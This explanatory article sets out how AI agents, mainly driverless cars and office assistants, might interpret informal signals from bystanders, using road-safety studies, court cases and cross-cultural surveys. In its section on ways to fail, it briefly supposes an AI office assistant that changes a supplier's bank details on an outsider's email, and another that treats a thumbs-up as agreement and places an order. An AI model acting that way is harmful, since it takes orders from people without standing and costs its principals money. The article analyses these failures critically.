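# How AI agents should interpret ambiguous signals from bystanders

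## What is a bystander's signal, and why is it hard for an AI agent?

AI agents, such as driverless cars and office assistants that read and send email, receive signals from people who have no right to instruct them. For example, a driverless car may be waiting at a junction to turn across the oncoming lane when a driver in that lane flashes their headlights.

The same flash could mean at least four things. The oncoming driver may be offering to wait so that the car can go first, or signalling that he is coming through and the car should stay where it is. He may also be warning of police further along the road, or pointing out that the car's own lights are off. Only the offer to wait gives the car a reason to turn, and the messages about police or lights have no bearing on the turn.

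Britain has dealt with this by giving the flash one official meaning. Under rules 110 and 111 in The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, drivers should flash only to let others know that they are there, and should never assume that a flash is an invitation to proceed. The government already held this view in 1967. Hansard (1967), the record of debates in the British Parliament, shows an MP suggesting in the Commons that many accidents came from confusion over whether flashing headlights were "affording or asserting right of way". Neil Carmichael, a junior transport minister, replied that a comprehensive code of flashes had been suggested in 1962 and had proved impracticable. He thought the only safe course was to take a flash to mean only that a vehicle was there. Another MP, Gresham Cooke, objected that the public used the signal widely and would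 not stop. Hansard (1968) records that he asked the government a year later to bring the Highway Code into line with "the two accepted practices of headlamp flashing", and that the minister refused.

Drivers still flash their headlights to let each other go first, even though the official rules treat a flash like a horn. An agent that knew only those rules would often misunderstand what the other driver wanted. An agent that learned from real traffic would pick up the customary meanings, but it would also pick up their ambiguity, and those meanings vary by country.

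### Who is signalling

A *principal* is a person or organisation whose instructions an agent is meant to act on, such as its developer, operator or user. A robotaxi's principals are the company that builds and runs it and the passenger who chooses the destination. An AI office assistant's principals are the AI company that developed it, the firm that deploys it and the employee who uses it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's Claude models should behave, uses the word in the same sense and has separate rules for anyone who is not a principal.

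An *official* is a person with legal power to direct others in a given place, such as a police officer controlling traffic. A *bystander* is anyone the agent meets who is neither its principal nor an official. Examples include an oncoming driver, a pedestrian at the kerb, and a stranger whose email arrives in the inbox.

Officials need their own category because they share only one trait with each of the other groups. An officer directing traffic at a junction can tell a self-driving car what to do and expect it to comply, as a principal can, but she did not hire the car and cannot change its destination or send it on her own errands. The passenger can choose any destination on offer but cannot authorise the car to drive past the officer's raised hand. The officer is a stranger to the agent, as a bystander is, but she does not depend on its goodwill because her power comes from the law. That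 power applies only within its domain, so controlling a junction gives her no say over what an office assistant does with its owner's files.

The categories are clearly defined but can be hard to apply at the roadside. Someone in a reflective jacket who is waving cars around a burst water main may be a road worker with authority to direct traffic, or a resident trying to help. The agent has to judge which from what it can see of the person.

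### What counts as a signal

An *informal signal* is a gesture, light, sound or phrase whose meaning comes from custom, such as a driver flashing their headlights to offer to wait. Signals defined by a written rule, such as red traffic lights, are not informal.

Signals also differ in whether they are deliberate. An *explicit cue* is an act meant to communicate, such as a wave, a headlight flash or an indicator. An *implicit cue* is movement or position that reveals intention without being a deliberate message, such as slowing down. This distinction is independent of whether a signal has written rules behind it. An indicator and a wave through a gap in traffic are both explicit, but the wave rests on custom alone.

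An implicit cue such as braking has one advantage as evidence over a headlight flash, because a driver who brakes has already begun to make room, while a flash commits the driver to nothing. It is best to read the two together. A flash from a car that is slowing is more likely to be an offer to give way, and a flash from a car that holds its speed is more likely to be a warning to keep clear. However, a car may also be slowing for another reason, such as to make a turn.

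According to the review *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018), drivers and pedestrians have no official set of signals for communicating with each other, most of the signals they use are ambiguous, and the kind of communication can differ between city and country roads.

### Meaning, knowledge and standing

When a stranger signals to an agent, the agent has to judge what the stranger meant, whether the stranger knows enough for the agent to rely on the signal, and whether the stranger has *standing*, the right to have a direction followed in this situation.

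Besides deciding whether a signal means "go" or "stop", the agent has to work out whether it was a message at all, and for whom. *Signalling*, a guide for learner drivers in Britain, lists questions to ask before acting on a headlight flash. They include what the other driver is trying to say, whether the signal is for you or another road user, whether the flash was an accident, whether it will be safe to move, and whether staying put is causing a hold-up. One might also ask whether the sender is honest, since fraudsters in Britain have flashed their headlights to invite drivers out of junctions, then crashed into them to claim on the insurance.

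A sender can be sincere and still lack the knowledge the receiver needs. In April 2024 a delivery driver in York, Florin Varga, turned right across a cycle lane after an oncoming motorist flashed to let him go. He hit a cyclist and broke bones in her neck. She had been on the far side of the other vehicle, which the judge told Varga was something "you didn’t know, and I am sure the other motorist didn’t know", according to road.cc's *£1,000 fine and 12-month ban for DPD delivery driver*. The motorist may well have meant exactly what Varga took him to mean, but he could promise only to hold his own car still, because he had not seen the cyclist.

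The same thing happens even when the sender takes some care. Road Traffic Accident Law's *Clarke v Winchurch 1969* summarises a case in which a bus driver stopped to let a car out of a junction and flashed his lights. He had looked in his mirror but had not seen a moped overtaking the bus, and it struck the car as it crept out. Thompsons Scotland, a law firm, describes a Scottish case, *Smith v Fowler*, in which a van in the lane nearer the centre of the road stopped and flashed a woman across. She turned and struck a car in the lane beyond. Altizer Law's *Who's At Fault When One Driver Waves* describes an Indiana case in which a truck driver checked his mirror and even got out to look before waving another motorist through. The truck blocked that motorist's view, and he or she collided with a vehicle passing it on the left. A stopped bus or truck gives the turning driver room but hides the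 lane the driver needs to check, so the offer tends to come just when the person accepting it can see least.

The offer can be split into two statements, "I will wait", on which the sender is the best authority, and "The road is clear", which depends on everybody else. People disagree about which of the two a wave conveys. Altizer Law cites a 2003 American decision in which the defence argued that the signal covered only the signaller's own lane and not the entire highway, and the court rejected the argument. However a court might later interpret the wave, a car deciding whether to turn should rely on it only to mean that the sender will wait, because the sender cannot ensure that the rest of the road is clear.

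Standing, meaning what a bystander has the right to decide, comes last because it is the easiest to overlook. The oncoming driver can give up his own turn without anyone's permission. That removes one reason for the car to wait, but it does not oblige the car to go, and it does not affect the cyclist's place on the road, which the driver has no right to give away. Similarly, in office work, a customer who is not the assistant's principal can withdraw only her own order.

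The answers to the three questions can vary independently. A pedestrian who runs into the road shouting that the bridge ahead has collapsed has no standing, but the car should stop because she probably has information it lacks. A police officer who beckons the car forward has standing, but may not have noticed the child stepping off the kerb behind her. If she waves towards a line of vehicles, she still has standing, but it is unclear which of them she wants to move. An agent that treated the questions as one, for example by assuming that a clear gesture is trustworthy, would misjudge all of these people.

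### Why a machine finds this difficult

People answer these questions in a second or two, mostly without noticing. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the motoring journalist Hogan argues that this social side of driving was always going to be the hard part for driverless cars. Drivers wave each other ahead at stop signs, look at faces to judge attention, and work out who goes first when the traffic lights fail. Hogan describes several situations that could confuse a driverless car. It may lose sight of the person directing traffic, or the person waving it through a red light may not be a police officer. An officer may also direct it onto a highway where it is not allowed to go, in which case the official's direction conflicts with limits set by a principal.

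Waymo, the American robotaxi company, issued a recall in November 2026 over how its cars handle junctions under manual traffic control. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall followed a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions and then briefly lost sight of the officer. Unlike a traffic light, which stays red until it changes, a raised hand can go out of sight while it still applies, so whoever saw it has to judge how long to keep obeying it.

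Two further difficulties have little to do with perception. First, a human driver who is unsure can raise an eyebrow or wave the other party on, and the two will usually sort it out, but a car with nobody at the wheel can't make these gestures. Second, a fleet runs on shared software, so a bad habit about flashing headlights that would be limited to one human driver can affect every car. The Waymo recall appears to cover all 4,488 cars the company operates, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

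### Three ways to fail

An agent *obeys wrongly* when it follows a signal from someone who lacked the knowledge or the standing to give it. Varga's turn in York is an example from driving, and a driverless car that turned because of the same flash would make the same mistake. An AI assistant with access to a firm's accounts might change a supplier's bank details because someone emailed from an unknown address and asked it to send the next payment to a new account.

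An agent *ignores wrongly* when it disregards a signal that it should have acted on. Rivers describes Waymo's cars failing to stay stopped for police officers' hand signals. It can also happen with bystanders, as when a car drives past a resident who is trying to wave it away from a flooded dip in the road. An AI assistant in an office can make the same mistake when an outsider emails to warn that a folder of customer records is open to the public. The sender has no right to instruct the assistant, but if the assistant discards the message for that reason, the folder stays open. It could instead pass the warning to its user without taking orders from the sender.

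An agent *misreads* a signal when it acts on a meaning the sender never had. In Safe Driving for Life's *Driving examiners give advice about flashing headlights* (2021), a British driving examiner describes a near miss. A learner named Emily was about to steer around some parked cars when an oncoming driver, who was slowing to turn into a side road, flashed his headlights. "He’s flashing me through", she said, and carried on. A driver waiting in the side road seems to have thought the flash was for him, and pulled out in front of her. Emily braked in time. The examiner doesn't settle whether the oncoming driver was inviting Emily, the other driver, or neither, but if both took the flash as an invitation, at least one was probably wrong. An office assistant can make the same mistake with a thumbs-up. Suppose it proposes a new price to a supplier, who replies with a thumbs-up only to show that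 she has seen the message. The assistant takes this as agreement and places the order.

Guarding against one of these failures can make another more likely. A car that never moves in response to flashed headlights will never hit a hidden cyclist because another driver signalled it to turn, but it may hold up the traffic behind it while the oncoming driver waits. If its makers extend the rule to all signals from strangers, it will drive past the resident signalling at the flood.

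## How do drivers and pedestrians actually use informal signals?

Most people on the road settle who goes first by watching how the other party moves, without waving, flashing their headlights or honking. Gestures are uncommon and seem to occur mostly when neither the rules nor the vehicles' movements have settled who goes first. Many gestures only express thanks.

### People mostly read movement

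In *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020) counted signals at six places in Leeds, Munich and Athens where people cross without traffic lights. Observers worked in pairs on weekdays in November and December 2017, outside the rush hour. One watched a pedestrian about to cross and the other watched the driver of an approaching vehicle, then they filled in a standard form together. Of 989 observations, the researchers kept the 701 in which the pedestrian and the vehicle reached the shared space at about the same time.

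No driver sounded the horn, and only two flashed their lights. About 4% of drivers and 6% of pedestrians made a hand gesture. By contrast, 89% of pedestrians looked towards the approaching traffic, and about 80% slowed down or stopped before crossing.

| Site | Who had priority | Driver slowed for the pedestrian | Driver made a hand gesture | Pedestrian made a hand gesture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
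| Leeds, intersection | Driver | 59 of 200 | 3 of 138 | 8 of 199 |
| Athens, intersection | Driver | 36 of 211 | 5 of 168 | 9 of 211 |
| Munich, intersection | Driver | 23 of 107 | 5 of 50 | 4 of 107 |
| Munich, traffic island | Driver | 10 of 87 | 3 of 53 | 9 of 87 |
| Munich, jaywalking spot | Driver | 0 of 25 | No record | 0 of 25 |
| Munich, zebra crossing | Pedestrian | 52 of 71 | 3 of 66 | 8 of 71 |

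The counts for drivers are less reliable, because the observers had no record of the driver's hands in about a third of the encounters. They also dropped eye contact from the form after a trial run because they found it too hard to establish. The speed limit was 50 km/h on nearly all of these roads, and Lee and colleagues expect more gesturing where traffic is slower.

The team also questioned 144 of the pedestrians straight after they had crossed. In Leeds and Athens, people relied much more on the vehicle, such as its speed and distance, than on anything the driver did. About half of them said they had used no information from the driver. In Munich the difference disappeared, but only 14 people answered there.

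Drivers seem to read each other in much the same way. In a verbal diary study by Felbel and colleagues (2025), drivers described the cues they noticed in lane changes on German motorways. According to Lee and Domeyer, in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions in the Age*, 45% of what they described was context, such as the spacing between vehicles. Another 42% was implicit cues, meaning movement along or across the lane, and only 13% was explicit cues such as indicators. Written rules govern indicators, so informal signals such as a flash or a wave must account for less than that 13%.

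The large share for context matters to anyone designing an agent, because software that looked only for signals would miss clues in the surrounding traffic. For example, when a car is closing on a slow lorry with an empty lane beside it, a driver behind can guess, before the car does anything, that it will probably pull out.

Drivers also have good reason not to rely on indicators alone. *Interpersonal Communication and Issues for Autonomous Vehicles* (Stanciu, Eby and colleagues, 2017) reviews 36 works on how road users communicate. In one of them, an American study of everyday driving, Sullivan and colleagues found that drivers indicated at only 71–75% of turns at intersections. Faw watched junctions for months and found that 92% of drivers indicated in moderate traffic but only 79% in heavy traffic. A missing indicator is therefore weak evidence that a car will go straight on, especially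 in heavy traffic.

Some of the movements people read are quite small. Lee and Domeyer describe a British experiment by Yang and colleagues (2024), which linked a driving simulator to a pedestrian simulator so that two people could meet on the same virtual street. Drivers moved sideways towards the pedestrian when they were going to yield and away when they were not, presumably to leave room to pass. In Sweden, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) studied drivers and cyclists meeting at a junction without traffic lights. These drivers also relied on movement, but their decisions to yield were affected too by whether the cyclist glanced at the car and kept pedalling.

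### Can pedestrians see a driver's eyes?

Many people would call eye contact the exception, since road safety advice often tells pedestrians to seek it. In *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019) tested whether pedestrians can see enough through a windscreen for eye contact to work.

Researchers photographed one car at six distances, from 5 to 30 metres, and in nine kinds of light. The driver was looking ahead, looking towards the camera or absent. In an online experiment, 180 people judged whether anyone was in the car, and another 180 judged where the driver was looking. Before they started, 66% of the participants said they try to make eye contact when crossing, and 79% believed pedestrians can do so through a windscreen.

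People said they couldn't see in 71% of their answers about whether there was a driver in the photographs, and in 87% of their answers about the driver's gaze. The figure for gaze was 91% at 15 metres and still 60% at 5 metres. When people did give an answer about gaze, they were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After the test, the share who believed in eye contact through the windscreen fell to 53%.

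AlAdawy and colleagues argue that a car travelling at 20 mph covers 30 metres in a little over three seconds, a shorter gap than pedestrians will usually accept. Someone who crosses in front of a moving car has therefore normally decided to go before they can see the driver's face. They suggest that people credit eye contact afterwards because they looked at the car and it then slowed.

The argument is convincing for a car that is still approaching, but less so for one that has already stopped a few metres away, which is when a driver is most likely to wave. The participants also looked at still photographs, which can't show a head turning. Drivers' eyes do affect people who can see them. In *The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety* (2022), viewers watched videos of an approaching car and held down a key whenever they felt it was safe to cross. They felt safe more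 of the time when the driver made eye contact.

The difficulty is also one-sided, because a pedestrian stands in the open while the driver sits behind glass. Stanciu and colleagues describe a field experiment by Guéguen, Meineri and Eyssartier in which pedestrians working for the researchers either stared at approaching drivers or did not. Drivers yielded 12.6% more often to the ones who stared. A pedestrian's gaze can therefore signal to a driver who is still too far away for the pedestrian to see. A driverless car with a good camera could use the same cue.

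### Where the rules leave the order open

Explicit signals are rare, but they are not spread evenly, so leaving them out of an agent's design could be a mistake. *Analysis of Driver and Pedestrian Gesture Use in the Boston Area* (Şahin İppoliti, Weibert and colleagues, 2025) examined video of ordinary driving for occasions when a driver yielded to a pedestrian. Gestures were more common in ambiguous situations than in ones regulated by formal rules.

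Noonan, Gershon and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast with a different method in *Quantifying the Role of Kinematic and Behavioral Features in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction*. They applied inverse reinforcement learning to real encounters, inferring the goals that would best explain what people did and giving each feature of the encounter a weight. At designated crossings, such as zebra crossings, the important features were the pedestrian's pauses, the time gaps and changes in acceleration. Elsewhere, distance and mutual gaze mattered more. This result concerns gaze rather than waving, but it also suggests that people attend more closely to each other when the road layout does less to settle who goes first.

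Pipkorn and colleagues (2025) studied how encounters between American drivers and pedestrians develop over time. They used a hidden Markov model, which treats an encounter as a sequence of states that cannot be observed directly, such as both parties signalling or only the driver signalling. Each state makes certain visible acts more or less likely and has some probability of leading to each of the others. The model estimates which state the pair was probably in at each moment from their recorded movement, gaze and waving.

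Lee and Domeyer report that 60% of the encounters they studied between drivers and pedestrians included two-way communication, usually near the beginning. Later, only one party was still sending cues. Two-way communication while moving was least common at zebra crossings and stop signs, where the markings or signs make it clearer who should go first.

Pipkorn and colleagues counted movement and gaze as well as waves, so their 60% doesn't contradict the 4% and 6% who gestured in the European cities. If a pedestrian walks up to the kerb and looks, and a driver then eases off the accelerator, they have exchanged cues without either raising a hand.

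Lee and Domeyer add that explicit cues become more frequent as a driver and pedestrian get closer. If so, many waves will come late in the encounter, when communication tends to run one way. A car should therefore not treat a late wave as proof that the person waving understands what the car is about to do.

In one study, drivers rarely gestured even though no rule set who went first. Schuler, Quante and colleagues (2022), in *Communication Between Drivers in a Road Bottleneck Scenario*, filmed a street in Braunschweig, Germany, where the pavement juts out on both sides and two cars can't easily pass at once, so drivers have to work out the order for themselves. In 100 encounters, the researchers identified 838 signals, of which 833 were forms of movement, counting constant speed and driving straight ahead, and five were hand gestures. Nobody flashed their headlights. The cameras, mounted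 on roadside masts, may have missed some gestures behind windscreens, but they probably didn't miss many flashes.

The drivers managed without gestures because one of them usually gave way early. In 89% of encounters, the first change in behaviour was defensive, either slowing down or moving to the side of the road. The driver who ended up going second made the first change in 77% of the encounters where either driver changed behaviour, mostly while still 20 to 30 metres away. The other driver often kept a steady speed. The driver who arrived second went through first in 60% of encounters, though a nearby side street may have distorted that figure by making drivers from one direction slow down for other reasons. Even so, an agent that assumed "first come, first served" would often have been wrong on this street.

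The most likely explanation for the difference between the Braunschweig and Boston results is that people gesture when neither the rules nor anyone's movement has settled who goes first. If two drivers both slow down and stop, their movement no longer shows who should go, so one of them will probably wave. Lee and colleagues similarly suggested that explicit signals may be more prominent in deadlocks and at short distances. This remains a hypothesis because none of these studies counted deadlocks separately.

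A signal can be rare overall but common in unclear encounters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a driver has 950 clear encounters and 50 unclear ones, and gestures in 2% of the clear encounters and 40% of the unclear ones. That makes 19 gestures in clear encounters and 20 in unclear ones, or about 4% of all encounters. The rate in unclear encounters could likewise be much higher than the overall rate in the European cities. A developer who trained an agent on a random sample of traffic would collect very few examples of the encounters in which it most needed to understand a wave.

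### Offers, requests and thanks

Road users also gesture to thank each other, not only to settle who goes first. Şahin İppoliti and colleagues describe drivers in the Boston-area videos using gestures to sort out the right of way and pedestrians using them to say thank you. A driver's wave to a waiting pedestrian is a *courtesy signal*, an informal signal that invites another road user to go first. The pedestrian's wave in reply is not a courtesy signal, because it doesn't invite anyone to do anything. At the Braunschweig bottleneck, three of the five hand gestures came after the cars had passed each other, and the researchers interpreted them as thanks.

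Thanks may also explain why 8 of the 71 pedestrians at the Munich zebra crossing made a hand gesture, a higher rate than at any of the three intersections in the European counts. The rule at the zebra crossing was clear, so pedestrians had little need to gesture to settle priority. But drivers slowed for pedestrians most often there, which gave pedestrians more to be thankful for. The data can't confirm this explanation, because Lee and colleagues merged waving, raising a hand in front and raising a hand to the side into a single category that covered the whole crossing.

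The shape of a gesture often doesn't show whether it means thanks or something else. The psychologist Renge, whose work Stanciu and colleagues summarise, listed blinking headlights as a way both to yield and to give thanks. Drivers in some places tap the horn to say thank you. In another study in the same review, Crowley-Koch, Van Houten and Lim tested a raised arm as a way for pedestrians to ask drivers to stop. They saw it as an advantage that the gesture turns easily into a thank-you wave. For a machine this is a drawback, because the same arm in much the same position can mean "please stop" and, a few seconds later, "thanks for stopping".

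The timing of a signal and what each party has already done are better guides to its meaning. A pedestrian's raised hand is probably a request if she is at the kerb and the car is still moving, and probably thanks if the car has stopped and she has stepped into the road.

Suppose a driverless car stops for a woman who wants to cross, and she lifts a hand in thanks as she walks out. If the software interprets this as "go ahead", the car will start to move while she is in front of it. The opposite mistake is less dangerous. If she stays on the kerb and waves the car on, and the software interprets the wave as thanks, both wait a little longer.

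A pedestrian who thanks a driver for stopping believes that the driver has seen her and will stay put, so she may stop watching the vehicle. A car that is thanked therefore has even more reason to remain where it is.

People have to learn these distinctions as well. Renge found that drivers with less than 2,000 kilometres of experience were 30% less accurate than experienced drivers at interpreting other drivers' formal signals. The gap was widest for informal signals such as flashing headlights.

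Nobody knows how many crashes result from misread signals. Stanciu and colleagues cite an American survey in which a false assumption about what someone else would do was the critical reason for 4.5% of crashes. That figure does not separate assumptions based on a signal from those made without one.

### Did the signal change what happened?

Gopalswamy, Saripalli and colleagues (2020) recorded ten American drivers on eight drives each for *Formalizing Human-Machine Communication in the Context of Autonomous Vehicles*. They analysed 1,738 moments when a pedestrian was within 10 feet of a crosswalk and the car was within 50 feet of it. Eye contact by the driver was strongly associated with yielding, and eye contact by the pedestrian was moderately associated with it. The videos can't show whether looking at the pedestrian led drivers to yield. Drivers may have yielded because they had noticed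 the pedestrian's face, or they may have decided to yield first and then looked to see whether the pedestrian was coming.

In a small experiment within the same study, the car had a sign reading "self-driving vehicle" on half of the drives, although the participant was driving as usual. With the sign on, drivers waved fewer pedestrians through, apparently because they were acting like a machine. They yielded about as often as before, and the pedestrians behaved no differently. This suggests that in ordinary encounters at a crosswalk, people often don't need a wave to cross. However, the drop in waving was only just statistically significant and was one of nine comparisons, so it could be due to chance.

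Experiments with staged pedestrians give better evidence about cause, because the researchers decide when the signal occurs. Stanciu and colleagues report several:

- Crowley-Koch and colleagues found that a raised arm increased yielding at crosswalks by 29% compared with no gesture.
- Zhuang and Wu compared several gestures and found that only one had a significant effect, a bent left arm with the palm facing the driver. It increased yielding by 12.9%, while drivers misinterpreted many of the others.
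- Guéguen, Eyssartier and Meineri found that a smile increased yielding by 12.8% at marked crosswalks and 11.2% at unmarked ones.

A pedestrian's signal can change what a driver does, even though most pedestrians never make one. There is much less evidence about the effect of drivers' signals. None of these experiments varied whether a driver waved or flashed their headlights and then measured whether the other party moved, so they didn't test the situation a driverless car faces when an oncoming driver flashes at it.

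Even a clear signal can do harm. Stanciu and colleagues also describe a laboratory experiment by Walker in which drivers had to react to cyclists at junctions. When the cyclists gave clear arm signals, the drivers understood them well and were much less likely to stop unnecessarily, but they took longer to react and there were more collisions. Stanciu and colleagues conclude that cyclists should signal well in advance. A machine that takes too long to interpret a person's arm signal could brake late for that person.

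The sender's intention is even harder to establish. In the York case, a camera at the junction could have recorded the oncoming motorist's flash and Varga's turn, but not whether the motorist was offering to wait. Most of the researchers who filmed traffic likewise had to infer what a gesture meant from what happened around it. Schuler and colleagues say further work is needed to find out whether drivers at the bottleneck moved as they did in order to negotiate.

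Asking people how they use informal signals has limits. Gopalswamy and colleagues had drivers think aloud on half of the drives to learn how they decided what to do about pedestrians. Most failed to convey their thoughts, which the researchers suspect was due to inadequate training. Thinking aloud also changed how often the drivers looked at pedestrians. The eye-contact experiments give another reason for caution, since most participants were confident in an ability that the photographs showed they mostly lacked.

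Even good reports from drivers, like those in Felbel and colleagues' diaries, show what the receiver noticed, not what the sender meant. Lee and colleagues questioned pedestrians after they crossed, but not the drivers they had met. To find out how often a wave is understood as intended, researchers would need to ask both parties about the same encounter.

The Boston sample is also limited to occasions when the driver yielded. It leaves out pedestrians who raised a hand and watched the car drive past, as well as drivers who waved to keep someone back. Pedestrians may therefore ask for priority more often than the videos suggest. Once a driverless car has stopped, a reasonable first guess is that a pedestrian's wave means thanks, but the Boston videos don't support making that guess while the car is still moving.

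## How much do the meanings change from place to place?

Drivers attach different meanings to the same informal signal, both between countries and within one country. It is harder to say how much they vary, because lists of national meanings rest largely on impressions, and the more careful comparisons between countries tested indicators and vehicle movement, not waves and headlight flashes.

### Disagreement within one country

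In 2025 the tyre maker Continental surveyed 2,000 Australian drivers about the unofficial signals they use. Two-thirds said a headlight flash warns of police or speed cameras, and 9% said it means "after you" (Carsales, *New study shows Aussies don't speak the same road language*, 2025). Others flash to tell someone their lights are off, or to vent.

These figures don't show how an Australian would interpret a flash at a junction. Carsales presents them as what drivers say a flash is, and Haghani (2025), in *A wave, a honk, or a headlight flash?*, as how drivers interpret one, but neither gives the wording of the question. Someone asked about flashes in general will probably picture an oncoming car on an open road, where a warning about police makes sense. The same person might take a flash as an invitation when waiting to turn across traffic. The 9% is therefore a poor estimate of how often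 a flash at a junction is an offer to wait.

Good evidence supports the police warning as a common Australian meaning. The motoring organisation NRMA describes it as a familiar habit, although it can be an offence in New South Wales. Carsales reports that in a 2026 survey of more than 1,000 Australians by the company Money, a quarter said they regularly warn other drivers about speed cameras or patrol cars, usually with their headlights or hands. About 39% said they never do. According to WhichCar, two-thirds of those who signal do so knowing that it may be illegal in some places.

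Australians also use one gesture for several purposes. In the Continental survey, 73% said they raise a hand to apologise, and Haghani points out that a raised hand can also mean thanks or a general acknowledgement. About 60% say thank you by waving in the mirror, 18% by putting an arm out of the window and 12% by using their indicators. A driver behind could easily mistake a flick of the indicators for the start of a lane change.

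A honk is similarly ambiguous. CarExpert reports that 72% of drivers use the horn to prompt someone who hasn't moved at a green light, and that the person in front may find this helpful or aggressive, or misunderstand it completely. More than a quarter of drivers told Continental that they honk in frustration, so the person in front has some reason to hear a honk as aggressive.

Age makes a difference too. When drivers notice that another car has a flat tyre, 46% point it out with a hand gesture, 19% flash their headlights and nearly a quarter do nothing. Drivers aged 45 to 60 are the most likely to gesture, while those aged 18 to 28 tend to flash. Carsales gives no percentages for the age groups, so the gap could be small. Even a large gap would be of little use to a driverless car, which often can't see the other driver.

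Most drivers don't seem to notice the confusion. According to Continental Tyres' *Continental Code of the Road*, 82% were at least somewhat confident that others understand unofficial signals. The same survey gives a reason to doubt drivers' self-reports. When another driver lets them merge, 86% said they give thanks always or most of the time, but only 36% said they receive thanks that often when they let someone in. Either many drivers overstate how often they give thanks, or many of their thanks go unnoticed.

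Continental published the survey to launch a "dictionary" of road signals, so it had an interest in finding confusion. An earlier survey of 2,000 Australians by the insurer Youi, described in *Unveiling Australia's Unofficial Road Rules*, suggests that people agree more about manners than about what signals mean. Haghani reports that about 90% of respondents knew they should wave when someone gives way to them, though only about 60% said they always do.

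### Opposite meanings in Japan

An Australian driver might confuse a police warning with an unrelated message, an offer to give way. In Japan, the same flash at the same junction can have opposite meanings, "I'm giving way" or "I'm not giving way". Fukuyama and Kita (2000) studied the danger this creates in *ドライバー間の慣習的合図「パッシング」の危険性に関するモデル分析*. They list four meanings that Japanese drivers give to a flash at an oncoming car: giving way, pointing out that its lights are on, warning of a speed trap, and calling for attention, which they treat as a refusal to give way.

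The figures come from a survey published in 1992, in which 824 drivers rated how often they used each meaning on a scale from 0 (not much) to 2 (often). Giving way averaged 0.86 and calling for attention averaged 0.34. Giving way was therefore more common, but not by enough for a driver to rule out the other meaning.

Fukuyama and Kita then built a model of what happens when drivers with different customs meet. A car on a main road approaches a T-junction where another car has edged out of the side road. If neither stops, they crash. Some drivers use the flash to give way, so they flash and stop when they are on the main road, and pull out of the side road when someone flashes at them. Others use it as a warning, so they flash and keep going on the main road, and stay put on the side road when flashed at. A third group has no custom and ignores flashes.

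Two drivers with the same custom understand each other, but a signal with two opposite meanings can be more dangerous than no signal. If one driver flashes to give way and the other takes it as a warning, both wait and lose a little time. If one driver flashes as a warning and the other takes it as an invitation, the other pulls out, and in the model they always crash. The researchers assumed that without a flash, the driver in the side road would misjudge the situation and pull out in one encounter in five.

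Fukuyama and Kita simulated 81 drivers on a square grid to see whether they would settle on a single meaning after enough bad experiences. The three groups occupied separate bands, and each driver met only the eight nearest neighbours and could switch to whichever custom promised the best results. When the researchers increased the penalty for accidents, the group with no custom disappeared, and drivers with opposite customs met directly at the border between their areas. In a run where the researchers also raised the stakes of giving way, all the drivers settled on the warning.

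The numbers in the simulation are invented and, unlike real drivers, its drivers know exactly which customs their neighbours follow. The simulation still shows that local customs can persist even when everyone would benefit from agreement. It also suggests that the most dangerous place for an agent may be a boundary between two customs, which needn't be a national border.

Regions of Japan also differ in how readily drivers give way. In one year's survey by the motoring organisation JAF, only 23% of about 9,400 vehicles observed at crosswalks without traffic lights stopped for a person waiting to cross, but in Nagano Prefecture the figure was 72.4%, Japan Today reports. The survey measured whether drivers stopped, not how they signalled, but its results help in interpreting signals. When a car slows before a crosswalk, a pedestrian in Nagano has more reason to expect it to stop than a pedestrian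 in most of the country.

### A worldwide list of signals

The widest comparison between countries is a review by Dong, Liu and colleagues (2024), *Towards Understanding Worldwide Cross-cultural Differences in Implicit Driving Cues*. Despite its title, it covers many explicit cues, including waves, flashes and horns. The table below lists some of its entries with other evidence about them.

| Signal | Country | Meaning or use in the review | Other evidence |
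|---|---|---|---|
| Headlight flash | Australia | Police nearby | Supported by Australian surveys |
| Headlight flash | Britain | Warning, for example of a fault in the sender's own car | Doubtful: drivers often flash to let others go first |
| Headlight flash | Japan | Apology or thanks, sometimes a reminder | Doubtful: the Japanese list for oncoming cars has neither apology nor thanks |
| Headlight flash | Italy | Warning, or in some regions thanks or a greeting | The review cites none |
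| Hand gesture | Germany | Beckoning invites another driver to go | A work on German customs |
| Hand wave | South Africa | Thanks or acknowledgement | The review cites none |
| Hand wave | Japan | A "shaka" wave for thanks | Doubtful: the gesture comes from Hawaii |
| Raised finger | Australia | Caution or warning | Doubtful: Australians describe it as a greeting on country roads |
| Horn | Germany | Very uncommon, and legal only as a warning | Consistent with street counts in Munich |
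| Horn | Greece | Very common, for traffic and social purposes | Doubtful: observers in Athens recorded none |
| Horn | India | Very common, for traffic, emotional and social purposes | Mostly websites and a magazine article |

Dong and colleagues drew on published research, blogs and the views of experts from various countries. They cite no source for any of the nine countries in their main list of flash meanings. For the horn, they cite several travel articles and personal blogs. Visitors are more likely to notice and write about what seems strange than what is typical, though a blogger can still be right about local habits. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that scientific studies of lights and gestures are very scarce.

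Several entries about flashing seem to describe hazard lights instead of headlights. A British driver whose car has a fault or who needs to stop urgently normally puts on the hazard lights. Dong and colleagues also include hazard lights in a separate table of headlight behaviour, so they may have combined reports about different lamps. A car that relied on the British entry would miss the invitation that Florin Varga accepted in York before he hit the cyclist.

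The entry for Japan also shows how a doubtful claim can spread. Haghani's article for a general audience repeats the review's claim that quick flashes in Japan can mean an apology or thanks. Someone who found the claim in both places might think two independent sources supported it. A language model that learned road customs from text on the web could make the same mistake.

The evidence against the Greek entry is weaker. Lee and colleagues' observers recorded no horns in 211 encounters at an Athens intersection, but these were between vehicles and pedestrians, outside the rush hour. Greek drivers may still honk at each other in heavy traffic.

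Meanings probably still differ between countries, even if many of the review's details are wrong. In the Philippines, for example, drivers at a crossroads often give way to whoever flashes their headlights first. A British driver who took that flash as an offer to wait would pull out just as the other car came through. Developers can use the review to find questions to check locally, but it isn't reliable enough to program into a car.

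### Indicators and movement across countries

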